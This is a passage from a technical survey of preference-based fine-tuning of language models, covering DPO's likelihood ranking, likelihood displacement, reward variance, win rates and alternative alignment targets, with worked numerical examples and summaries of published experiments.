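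If 80 per cent of raters prefer $y_w$ to $y_l$ and $\beta = 0.1$, perfect training raises the log-probability of $y_w$ relative to $y_l$ by $10 \ln 4$, or about 13.9 nats. If the reference model favoured $y_l$ by 20 nats, the best policy still favours it by 6.1 nats and generates it about 460 times as often as $y_w$. Yet the implicit reward gap is $0.1 \times 13.9 = 1.39$, which corresponds to a predicted preference of exactly 80 per cent for $y_w$, so the implicit rewards match the raters' preferences even though the likelihoods put the two responses in the wrong order. With $\beta = 0.05$, the increase would be 27.7 nats and $y_w$ would become the more likely response.

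Chen and colleagues used this formula to calculate the accuracy that perfect training would reach on AlpacaFarm, where four people had judged each pair. Since they did not know every model's $\beta$, they tried five values from 0.01 to 10 and reported the lowest, median and highest results. Measured per token, the median ideal accuracy for Zephyr after DPO was 98 per cent, while its actual accuracy was 54 per cent. Measured over whole responses, the figures were 99 and 42 per cent.

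These ideals are probably too high. The formula applies to whole responses, but the team appears to have calculated the per-token ideal by using per-token averages without also dividing the push by the response length. For two responses of 100 tokens each, a push of 13.9 nats is only 0.14 nats per token.

The ideals for whole responses are also hard to explain. The lowest one for Zephyr is 90 per cent, which must come from $\beta = 10$, where preferences shift the model least. There, even a unanimous vote, which the team treated as 99.9 per cent, adds only 0.7 nats in favour of the preferred response. Zephyr ranked 41.5 per cent of the pairs correctly before DPO, so to reach 90, the reference model would have to favour the wrong response by less than 0.7 nats, a factor of two, in about half of all pairs, but the log-probabilities of whole responses usually differ by far more.

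### How far the loss must fall to reverse an order

The actual models did little to correct wrong orders, and a theorem by Chen and colleagues helps to explain why. Suppose the reference model favours the dispreferred response by $c$ nats, and let $m$ be the preferred response's lead under the policy. The DPO loss on the pair is $-\log\sigma(\beta(m + c))$. The likelihood order is right when $m \ge 0$, and since the loss falls as $m$ grows, this happens exactly when

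$$\text{loss} \;\le\; -\log \sigma(\beta c).$$

The table gives this threshold for $\beta = 0.1$, along with the preference that the model must predict in order to reach it.

| Wrong lead in the reference model | Loss required | Predicted preference required |
|---|---|---|
| 0 nats | 0.693 | 50% |
| 5 nats | 0.474 | 62% |
| 20 nats | 0.127 | 88% |
| 50 nats | 0.0067 | 99.3% |
| 100 nats | 0.00005 | 99.995% |

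The model must therefore overstate the preference to reverse a lead of 20 nats on a pair that splits 80 to 20. The average loss is a poor guide to how many pairs the model ranks correctly, because the threshold for a correct ranking differs from pair to pair.

The team tuned GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B three times each on HH-RLHF and tracked a sample of 1,000 training pairs. In the Pythia run they describe in most detail, DPO had corrected fewer than 10 per cent of the wrongly ordered pairs by the time the held-out loss was lowest. The training loss had fallen mainly because DPO widened the gaps on pairs that the reference model already ranked correctly. Likelihood ranking accuracy did not improve substantially until long after the model had begun to overfit.

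Some of the hardest pairs have questionable labels. In one, a user who has asked about VPN services says they will check a review site. The dispreferred reply is "You're welcome." The preferred reply is a long paragraph of further advice, and its log-probability under the reference model is 458 nats lower. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss on this pair would have to fall to about $10^{-20}$ to reverse the ranking. In another pair, the preferred reply is a list of more than twenty bath toys that breaks off mid-phrase.

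Ranking more pairs correctly does not necessarily improve the model's writing either. Early in a Pythia training run, likelihood ranking accuracy and win rate rose together. Later, accuracy kept rising while win rate fell, even though the loss on test data was still declining. Chen and colleagues also trained versions of DPO that multiplied the reference model's term by a factor between 0 and 2. The two measures moved together when the factor was at least 1.25, which keeps the reference model's influence strong. They suspect that a policy far from its reference model loses some of the writing ability it gained in pretraining, which would explain the pattern, but they did not test this separately.

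### Objections to the likelihood order

Length accounts for much of the low accuracy. On SHP, every model in the study scored between 23 and 25 per cent on whole responses, from GPT-2 to the 7-billion-parameter chat models. A rule that always ranked the shorter response first would get the same score if people preferred the longer response in about three quarters of pairs.

Averaging over tokens removes most of this effect, but the average no longer measures how likely the policy is to write a response. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to sample from length-adjusted probabilities. *SimPO* (2024) introduced its per-token score to reduce the mismatch between DPO's reward and the likelihood used in generation. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) says that this score makes the reward order match the likelihood order, which DPO often fails to do. But the two orders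 are guaranteed to match only for responses of equal length. Suppose a 100-token response averages −1.0 nats per token and a 10-token response averages −1.2. SimPO gives the long response the higher score, but the policy is $e^{88}$ times as likely to write the short one.

Even between responses of equal length, likelihood order may be the wrong criterion, because a good answer can be worded in thousands of ways. Suppose a policy gives the everyday explanation of the blue sky 90 per cent of the time, in a thousand equally likely wordings, and writes "Because of the sun" 1 per cent of the time. Each good wording has a probability of 0.09 per cent, so each ranks below the bad answer, though the policy gives a good answer 90 times as often. Chen and colleagues use likelihood ranking accuracy to study how training works and do not recommend it as a measure of quality.

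The KL penalty is also meant to preserve the reference model's odds unless the reward is enough to justify changing them. In the 20-nat example, the exact solution of the objective the developers chose has the wrong likelihood order. They can call that a fault only if they also reject the objective or the value of $\beta$.

### When the preferred response loses probability

Training can also make preferred responses less likely than they were at the start. In the first DPO example, A's log-probability rose by 2.5 and B's fell by 6. If A's had instead fallen by 5 and B's by 13.5, the implicit reward gap and the loss would have been the same, but A would have become about 150 times less likely than before.

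Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. It can happen even when the model ranks the two responses correctly. In their experiments, both responses often became less probable while the preferred one stayed more probable than the other. They consider displacement benign if the lost probability goes to responses that are just as good, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

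Both kinds appeared when they trained models on a single prompt with one-token answers. Training Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" cut the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to as little as 0.03, and much of the lost probability went to other spellings such as "yes". Training OLMo 1B to prefer "No" to "Never" cut the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01 and raised the probability of "Yes".

The geometry of the network can produce this result. A language model computes each token's logit by multiplying its internal representation of the text so far by a list of weights for that token. Suppose the weights are (1, 0) for "No", (1.2, 1) for "Never" and (−1, 0) for "Yes", where the first number stands for disagreement and the second for emphasis. Training on "No" over "Never" moves the representation along the difference between their weights, (−0.2, −1). A step equal to this difference lowers the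 logit of "Never" by 1.24 and that of "No" by 0.2, and raises that of "Yes" by 0.2. "No" then loses probability if "Yes" was initially at least three times as likely as "Never". Training also changes the weights, which raises "No", so the outcome depends on which effect is stronger.

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a score that predicts the fall. Let $a$ be the sum of the network's internal representations at each token of the preferred response, and $b$ the same sum for the other response. The score is

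$$\mathrm{CHES} = a \cdot b - \|a\|^2,$$

and a higher value means a larger expected fall. They ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by this score and trained models on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. The fall in preferred responses followed the ranking exactly, and in the lowest-scoring group preferred responses gained probability. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict the fall. Length matters here too. If all the representations were identical, the score would be proportional to the preferred response's length times the other response's extra length, so pairs with a longer dispreferred response would score higher.

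Displacement did serious damage in a safety experiment. Researchers had Llama 3 8B Instruct write two responses to each unsafe prompt, labelled refusals as better, and trained the model on the pairs with DPO. Its refusal rate fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent. For more than 70 per cent of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so most training pairs contained similar texts. Training on only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop. Adding a loss term that rewards imitating the preferred response also prevented it, but raised the refusal rate less than filtering the pairs did. The researchers do not claim that such damage is universal, and they note that DPO usually improves general instruction following.

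### Later measurements and explanations

Studies from 2025 and 2026 have found falling response probabilities in many settings. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that both responses lose probability on test pairs as well as training pairs. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) finds the same in a 410-million-parameter Pythia, with probability moving to outputs the model was already confident about. *Surgical Post-Training* (2026) finds that the preferred response's implicit reward stops growing late in training while the rejected response's drops sharply. It argues that this makes DPO a poor fit for reasoning, where an answer has to be correct and not merely better than another.

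Not every report of displacement meets the definition. *ACPO* (2026), on models that process images and text, describes displacement under DPO when the preferred response's implicit reward falls to about +2 and the rejected response's to −25. Because the preferred response's implicit reward is still positive, that response is more probable than under the reference model, and its probability has fallen only from an earlier peak.

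Explanations differ for why the preferred response's probability falls. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points to the logarithm in the loss. Halving the dispreferred response's probability from 0.02 to 0.01 lowers the loss as much as doubling the preferred one's from 0.4 to 0.8, so a small change in a low probability has a large effect. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) finds that one training step on a single pair raises the preferred response's probability, and suggests that the fall comes from other pairs with similar meanings. Those pairs may contribute, but they cannot be the whole explanation, because Razin and colleagues saw large falls over a full run on one prompt.

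*Differential Information Distribution* (2025) argues that a fall in the preferred response's probability can be part of successful learning, as the policy spreads probability from the reference model's most likely responses to a wider range. The formula for the best policy supports a version of this. Suppose three responses are equally likely under the reference model and have rewards of 2, 0 and −1, with $\beta = 1$. The best policy gives them probabilities of 84, 11 and 4 per cent. If the data compare only the second and third, the preferred response should fall from 33 to 11 per cent, because the first response has a much higher reward.

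Such a dataset contains nothing about the better response, so DPO cannot direct probability to it. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) prove in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* that the DPO loss also follows from a version of the reinforcement learning objective in which the penalty for drifting covers only responses in the data. For a response whose probability has changed by a factor $t$, that penalty is proportional to $t\log t$, which is lowest at $t = 1/e$, or about 0.37. Suppose some response outside the data has at least as high a reward as those in it. Moving probability to it then does not reduce the expected reward, and it lowers the penalty until every response in the data, preferred or not, has at most 37 per cent of its original probability. The result describes solutions that the loss permits, but does not prove that training finds them.

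Their experiments suggest that training does move in that direction. They tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on TL;DR summaries for four passes through the data. Of the preferred responses that lost probability in the first pass, 99.63 per cent kept losing it in each of the next three. Over the same run, the DPO-tuned model's win rate against the starting model fell from 51.8 per cent after one pass to 45.0 after two and 34.7 after four.

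They also tested a loss called SquaredPO, whose penalty is lowest at $t = 1$. Preferred responses still lost probability, but much less, and only 4.21 per cent of those whose probability fell in the first pass kept losing it. The win rate was 51.0 per cent after four passes, so SquaredPO avoided the decline but hardly improved on the starting model. The team used standard settings for DPO and did not tune them for the new loss.

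## What a correct ranking leaves open about the text a model writes

Suppose a policy writes three responses equally often. One reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2, and another scores them 0, 1 and 5. Both models put the responses in the same order, so they have the same ranking error on any set of labels. They may or may not lead to the same text, depending on how the developers use the scores.

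### Choosing a draft and changing the policy

In best-of-$n$ sampling, the policy writes $n$ drafts and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. With two drafts, the user gets the best response if the policy writes it at least once, and the worst only if the policy writes it twice. Regularised reward maximisation, the objective behind PPO and DPO, instead multiplies each response's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. The table gives the probabilities of the three responses, from worst to best.

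| Use of the scores | Scores 0, 1, 2 | Scores 0, 1, 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Best of two drafts | 1/9, 3/9, 5/9 | 1/9, 3/9, 5/9 |
| Regularised reward, $\beta = 1$ | 0.09, 0.24, 0.67 | 0.01, 0.02, 0.98 |

A guarantee about ranking error applies directly to best-of-two sampling. If the error is measured on pairs of independent drafts from the policy, it equals the probability that a reader would have preferred the discarded draft. With $n$ drafts and labels that follow one fixed order, the choice is wrong only if the reward model ranks a worse draft above the best one. The probability of this is at most $n(n-1)/2$ times the ranking error, so for eight drafts and a ranking error of 1 per cent it is at most 28 per cent.

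A correct ranking guarantees less for the regularised policy, because its probabilities depend on the gaps between scores as well as their order. Scores of 0, 0.01 and 0.02 also have the right order, but with $\beta = 1$ they change no probability by more than half a percentage point. Conversely, a score that is 0.5 too high may leave the order intact, but with $\beta = 0.1$ it multiplies that response's odds by $e^5$, or about 148. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, show that the harm from errors in the reward can grow exponentially with the size of the errors and with $1/\beta$. The regularised policy does better than best-of-two, though, when the reward model narrowly misorders two almost equal responses. It writes them almost equally often, while best-of-two favours the wrong one by 5 to 3 when they are the top two.

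Best-of-$n$ may still get most of the available reward. Monteiro Paes and colleagues substitute the DPO formula for the reward into its average under each policy, which gives the exact gain from optimal tuning:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r] = \beta\big(\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\|\pi^*)\big) = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\Big(r,\ \frac{e^{r/\beta}}{Z}\Big).$$

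Estimating the covariance requires only samples from the untuned model, so the researchers could estimate the highest reward that any method can reach for a given KL divergence. On a safety task and a summarisation task, best-of-$n$ came close to this limit, while PPO, DPO and GRPO (another reinforcement learning algorithm) fell well short of it.

In the example with three responses, best-of-two achieves 98 per cent of the largest possible gain for its KL divergence when the scores are 0, 1 and 2, and 88 per cent when they are 0, 1 and 5. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) shows that best-of-$n$ with a fixed $n$ cannot in general reproduce the regularised policy. A soft version, with an adjustable preference for high scores, approaches that policy at a rate of $1/n$. Both methods require the policy to generate $n$ drafts for every answer.

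### Reward models as teachers

Developers who want the model to write only one draft per answer have to change the policy, usually with gradient updates. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a reward model can rank every response correctly and still make this training very slow.

The reason is easiest to see in a policy that has a separate logit for each response. The slope of the average reward with respect to the logit of response $y$ is

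$$\pi(y \mid x)\,\big(r(x,y) - \bar r(x)\big),$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward under the policy. If all the responses that the policy is likely to write have almost the same score, every slope is close to zero. For two equally likely responses, a gap of 0.01 gives slopes a hundred times smaller than a gap of 1.

Razin and colleagues measure the spread by the variance of the reward over the policy's own responses. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to this variance to the power $-1/3$. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. The result applies to language models that write one token at a time, and it holds for both the true reward and the one used in training. It assumes very small training steps and exact gradients.

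A second theorem covers policies with a separate logit for each response. For any starting policy, some perfectly accurate reward model makes training arbitrarily slow, while another that misorders almost every pair makes it fast. The inaccurate model scores a single good response far above the others and reverses the order of the rest, so with 100 responses it orders at most 2 per cent of pairs correctly. A third theorem shows that the best reward model depends on the policy, because a reward model may give clearly different scores to the responses one policy writes but not to those another writes.

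To test this, they treated a strong reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward and trained five others on its labels. The training sets differed in how many prompts had response pairs generated by the policy, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia. A sixth reward model ranked responses in exactly the same order as ArmoRM but with smaller gaps between their scores. All the scores were on a common scale.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
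|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| None | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Exact order, narrow gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate model raised the true reward significantly more slowly than less accurate ones. After one pass through the prompts, the correlation between reward variance and the rise in true reward was 0.83, compared with −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's responses. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

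These correlations cannot separate the effect of variance from that of accuracy, because the five trained models fall in the same order on variance as on accuracy on the policy's responses. Only the sixth model, which the team built for the purpose, separates the two. It shows that the gaps between rewards matter, but ordinary reward models may seldom combine such high accuracy with such low variance. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the imperfect reward models and sometimes fell. Accurate models also tended to reach a given true reward with less drift from the starting policy.

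In a second experiment, the team trained several policies with four public reward models. The least accurate reward model had the highest variance for every policy. Training with it produced the largest rise in its own score, but not the largest rise in the true reward. The best reward model differed from policy to policy.

A defender of the ranking view can reply that slow training comes from the spacing of the scores, which developers can change without changing their order. Multiplying all the scores by ten multiplies their variance by a hundred, but it also makes the KL penalty ten times weaker relative to the reward. Developers can also replace each response's score with the share of the policy's own responses that it outranks. If ties are rare, these shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their variance is about 1/12 on every prompt. This reward depends only on the order, but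 it spreads out near-synonyms as widely as good and bad answers.

### Win rate as the target

A response's win rate is the share of responses it beats. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, argue that without further assumptions, preference data can justify only some form of win rate as a measure of a policy.

They ask two things of a measure. If the policy and its opponent each write just one response, the measure should be an increasing function $h$ of the probability that people prefer the policy's response. And if a policy is a mixture of two others, its value should be the same mixture of theirs, with similar rules for prompts and opponents. Every policy is a mixture of policies that always write one response, so these requirements leave only

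$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_0}\big[h\big(P(y \succ y_0 \mid x)\big)\big],$$

where $y_0$ is the opponent's response. Ranking accuracy on a fixed set of pairs fails the second requirement because it ignores how often the policy writes each response. Average reward passes if the Bradley-Terry model holds, in which case it equals this expression with $h$ as the log-odds, apart from a constant.

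The theorem does not specify $h$, and the choice can change which policy counts as better. Suppose one policy wins 70 per cent of comparisons on every prompt, and another wins 99 per cent on half the prompts and 35 per cent on the other half. The plain win rate is higher for the first policy, at 70 per cent against 67. The average log-odds are higher for the second, at 1.99 against 0.85. Choosing $h$ therefore raises the question of size again, because it determines how much a near-certain win counts compared with a narrow one.

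This account implies an ideal distribution, though it doesn't assume one. Without a KL penalty, the best policy for each prompt always writes a response with the highest average against the chosen opponent, and varying its responses has no benefit. When preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, that response is the same for every $h$ and every opponent.

Zhang and Ranganath prove that DPO's loss can improve while the win rate gets worse. One reason is that training can shift probability to bad responses outside the training pairs (likelihood displacement). Using fresh pairs does not remove the problem, because the loss is still not a win rate of the form above.

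They also analyse supervised fine-tuning on the winning responses, when both responses in each pair come from the model itself. A perfect fit then has a win rate against the original model of

$$\frac12 + 2\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{Var}_{y}\big[\bar P(y \mid x)\big],$$

where $\bar P(y \mid x)$ is the average probability that $y$ beats another of the model's responses. This is best-of-two with the annotator as the judge, and it cannot win more than two thirds of the time.

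The experiments show that practice is far from this theory. Zhang and Ranganath trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on labels from a judge model that also measured the win rates. On HH-RLHF with $\beta = 0.001$, the model trained by reinforcement learning with a learned reward model won 70.5 per cent of comparisons with the starting model. The win rate fell to 42.0 per cent when the judge itself replaced the learned reward model, although this should have helped. No choice of $h$ was best in every setting. The drop in training loss predicted the win rate better than $h$, $\beta$ or the preference model did, so the main obstacle was optimisation, as in the work on reward variance.

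A model can also have a high win rate and still write poor responses. Monteiro Paes and colleagues give the example of a response that opens with a refusal and then supplies the malicious instructions anyway. It may beat a response that supplies them directly, even though both are unacceptable.

Ranking error is still useful if win rate is the target, because it limits how far a reward model's estimate of the win rate can be from the true value. Suppose a reward model compares a policy's responses with an opponent's, prefers the policy's response in 75 per cent of all comparisons, and misranks 10 per cent of them. The true win rate must lie between 65 and 85 per cent, because the estimate can be wrong only on the misranked pairs. This range holds only if the 10 per cent is measured on the tuned policy's own responses, which the training pairs may cover poorly.

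### An ideal language model as the target

*Beyond RLHF* (2025) argues that nobody has justified the usual reinforcement learning objective as a goal. With a fixed $\beta$, more data never takes the policy all the way to what people prefer, because the penalty holds it near the reference model. If $\beta$ shrinks to zero as the data grow, the policy ends up writing a single response to each prompt. The paper instead assumes that there is an ideal language model $\pi^*$ and that people's preferences reveal its probabilities:

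$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)^\gamma}{\pi^*(y \mid x)^\gamma + \pi^*(y' \mid x)^\gamma}.$$

This is a Bradley-Terry model with $\gamma \log \pi^*$ as the score. The paper derives three training methods from it. One resembles DPO, but its loss uses the policy's probabilities without dividing by the reference model's, and it adds an explicit KL penalty. Another trains the policy to reproduce a reward model's predicted preferences. The third is ordinary reinforcement learning with a bonus for entropy, a measure of how varied the policy's responses are. For the first method without its penalty, the guarantee is, up to constants,

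$$\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \| \hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; \frac{C}{\gamma^2}\cdot\frac{\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $n$ is the number of pairs, $\Pi$ is a finite set of policies that must contain $\pi^*$, and $C$ measures how well the data cover the responses that $\pi^*$ writes. The hidden constants can grow exponentially with the range of the scores.

This is a stronger conclusion than any ranking theorem gives, because it covers the whole distribution of the text. But it depends on $\gamma$, which can't be inferred from the comparisons. The sky pair's 70 to 30 split fits both an ideal model that writes A 2.3 times as often as B ($\gamma = 1$) and one that writes A thousands of times as often as B ($\gamma = 0.1$), so more labels would not distinguish them. Developers set $\gamma$ by hand, as they do $\beta$.

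The assumption also implies that two responses people like equally are equally likely under $\pi^*$. If one answer can be worded in a thousand ways and another in only one, and people like all these responses equally, the ideal model gives the first answer a thousand times as often. The usual objective avoids this by starting from the reference model's probabilities, whereas the entropy bonus is equivalent to penalizing drift from a uniform distribution over all texts.

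The paper also presents its theory as the first confirmation that reinforcement learning beats DPO, because its upper bound on the error can be smaller for the third method than for the first. A smaller bound doesn't prove that the error itself is smaller.

In experiments on TL;DR with a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia, GPT-4 preferred the new DPO-like method's summaries to human-written ones 59.0 per cent of the time, against 55.6 per cent for DPO. Adding the entropy bonus to reinforcement learning raised its win rate from 82.0 to 84.0 per cent. Both gains are small compared with the 26-point gap between DPO and reinforcement learning. On chat with an 8-billion-parameter Llama, the DPO-like method's length-adjusted AlpacaEval score was 53.2, against 44.7 for DPO, but the two methods scored similarly on two other benchmarks. The new methods were also trained with the KL penalty that the theorems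 leave out.

### The distribution of preferred responses as the target

Higuchi and Suzuki (2025), in *Direct Density Ratio Optimization*, do without the Bradley-Terry model altogether. Their method, DDRO, uses single responses that people have labelled good or bad. Its target is $p^+$, the distribution of the good ones, and $p^-$ is the distribution of the bad ones. They assume that the reference model is a mixture of the two,

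$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} = t\,p^+ + (1-t)\,p^-,$$

with the same share $t$ for every prompt. This holds if people label the reference model's own responses and approve of the same share on each prompt.

If the policy takes the place of $p^+$, the mixture formula gives an estimate of $p^-$, and so of the ratio between the two. DDRO trains this ratio as a classifier that separates good responses from bad. With $t = \tfrac12$, the losses on a good and a bad response are

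$$\log 2 - \log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \log 2 - \log\frac{2\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} - \pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}.$$

The first is supervised fine-tuning on the good responses. The second fits the rest of the mixture to the bad responses. Higuchi and Suzuki prove that if the model class contains $p^+$, the policy converges to it as the data grow, whatever the structure of people's preferences.

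This kind of consistency differs from consistency in ranking theory and is less exclusive, since supervised fine-tuning on the good responses alone also converges to $p^+$, without the mixture assumption. The theorem's error is the average squared difference between the two models' probabilities for whole responses. If neither model gives any response a probability above 0.001, that error is at most one in a million, even if the two models never write the same text.

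Training is also unstable, because the loss on a bad response grows without limit as the model's probability for that response approaches twice the reference model's. Higuchi and Suzuki altered the loss to prevent this. In *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment*, Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues (2026) point out that the guarantee does not cover the altered loss. They estimate $p^+/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ instead, which the mixture assumption keeps below $1/t$. Their bound also drops a factor of $1/m^2$, which is enormous for long texts because $m$ is the lowest nonzero probability that $p^+$ gives to any response.

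On one dataset of individually labelled responses, an 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 17.3 per cent on length-adjusted AlpacaEval when tuned with the relative method, 15.7 with DDRO and 9.3 with KTO, an older method for such labels. On a dataset that also exists as pairs, the relative method scored 17.1, DDRO 17.3 and DPO 16.0. With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen, DPO scored 12.4 and the relative method 8.8.

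The authors of both methods describe convergence to "true human preference", but Takahashi and colleagues explain that they mean only the distribution of responses that an annotator prefers. When the labels come from pairs of the reference model's responses, that distribution is

$$p^+(y \mid x) = 2\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\bar P(y \mid x),$$

so even a perfect result wins at most two thirds of comparisons with the reference model. The implicit reward then ranks responses by their average number of wins, which is the Borda count again. In the vaccine example, with three equally likely responses, the target policy writes B 42 per cent of the time, A 36 and C 22, although a majority prefers A to B. Dropping the Bradley-Terry assumption therefore leads to the same order as the logistic loss does when people compare all pairs equally often.

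### What comparisons cannot supply

The competing targets differ mainly in how much more often a policy should write a better response than a worse one. The table applies them to the three equally likely responses, with preferences that follow the Bradley-Terry model for each set of scores. The win rate is measured against the reference model.

| Target | Scores 0, 1, 2 | Scores 0, 1, 5 |
|---|---|---|
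| Regularised win rate, $\beta = 1$ | 0.27, 0.33, 0.40 | 0.25, 0.30, 0.45 |
| Distribution of preferred responses | 0.20, 0.33, 0.47 | 0.17, 0.28, 0.55 |
| Ideal language model, $\gamma = 1$ | 0.09, 0.24, 0.67 | 0.01, 0.02, 0.98 |
| Ideal language model, $\gamma = 0.5$ | 0.02, 0.12, 0.87 | 0.00, 0.00, 1.00 |

All four rows have the same order. A defender of the ranking view can say that the comparisons support this order, and that the rest comes from the choice of target and of constants such as $\beta$ and $\gamma$.

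Repeated comparisons give some information about the size of the gap between two responses, since a 95 to 5 split suggests a wider gap than a 70 to 30 split. But calculating the size of that gap from the split requires an assumption about why people disagree. Sun and colleagues derive the Bradley-Terry model from annotators whose errors follow a logistic distribution, and an older model from errors that follow a normal distribution. Both models put every pair in the same order, but a 99 per cent preference implies a gap 5.4 times as wide as a 70 per cent preference under the first model and 4.4 times as wide under the second.

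How people split between two responses can also fail to reflect how much the difference matters. Nearly everyone prefers a response without an obvious spelling mistake, and nearly everyone prefers accurate medical advice to dangerous advice, so the Bradley-Terry model gives the two improvements similar score gaps. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, use this example and prove that no algorithm given only the winner of each comparison can always pick the best available model, even if all the labels come from one person with coherent preferences. In their illustration, one model corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, while another improves the style on two prompts. The second model wins two of the three comparisons, although the medical correction is worth 100 and each stylistic improvement 0.2.

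Training makes such trade-offs in any case. When Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation examples through a DPO run, the average loss fell, but for 27 per cent of the examples the loss ended higher than it began. The theorem applies to both DPO and reinforcement learning from comparisons, so using a different loss on the same labels cannot remove the limit.

Whitfill and Slocum propose asking annotators how much they would pay to replace one response with the other. Five annotators priced more than 25,000 pairs and reported that each took about 6 to 10 per cent longer than an ordinary comparison. A model trained on the prices predicted new ones with 56 per cent less squared error than a DPO model trained on the comparisons. Part of that advantage may come from a difference in units, because DPO's training does not tie its scores to money. The annotators also did not have to pay the prices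 they stated. Whitfill and Slocum prove that maximising the fitted reward selects the best available model if every pair of responses to every prompt has a price and money measures value on the same scale throughout.
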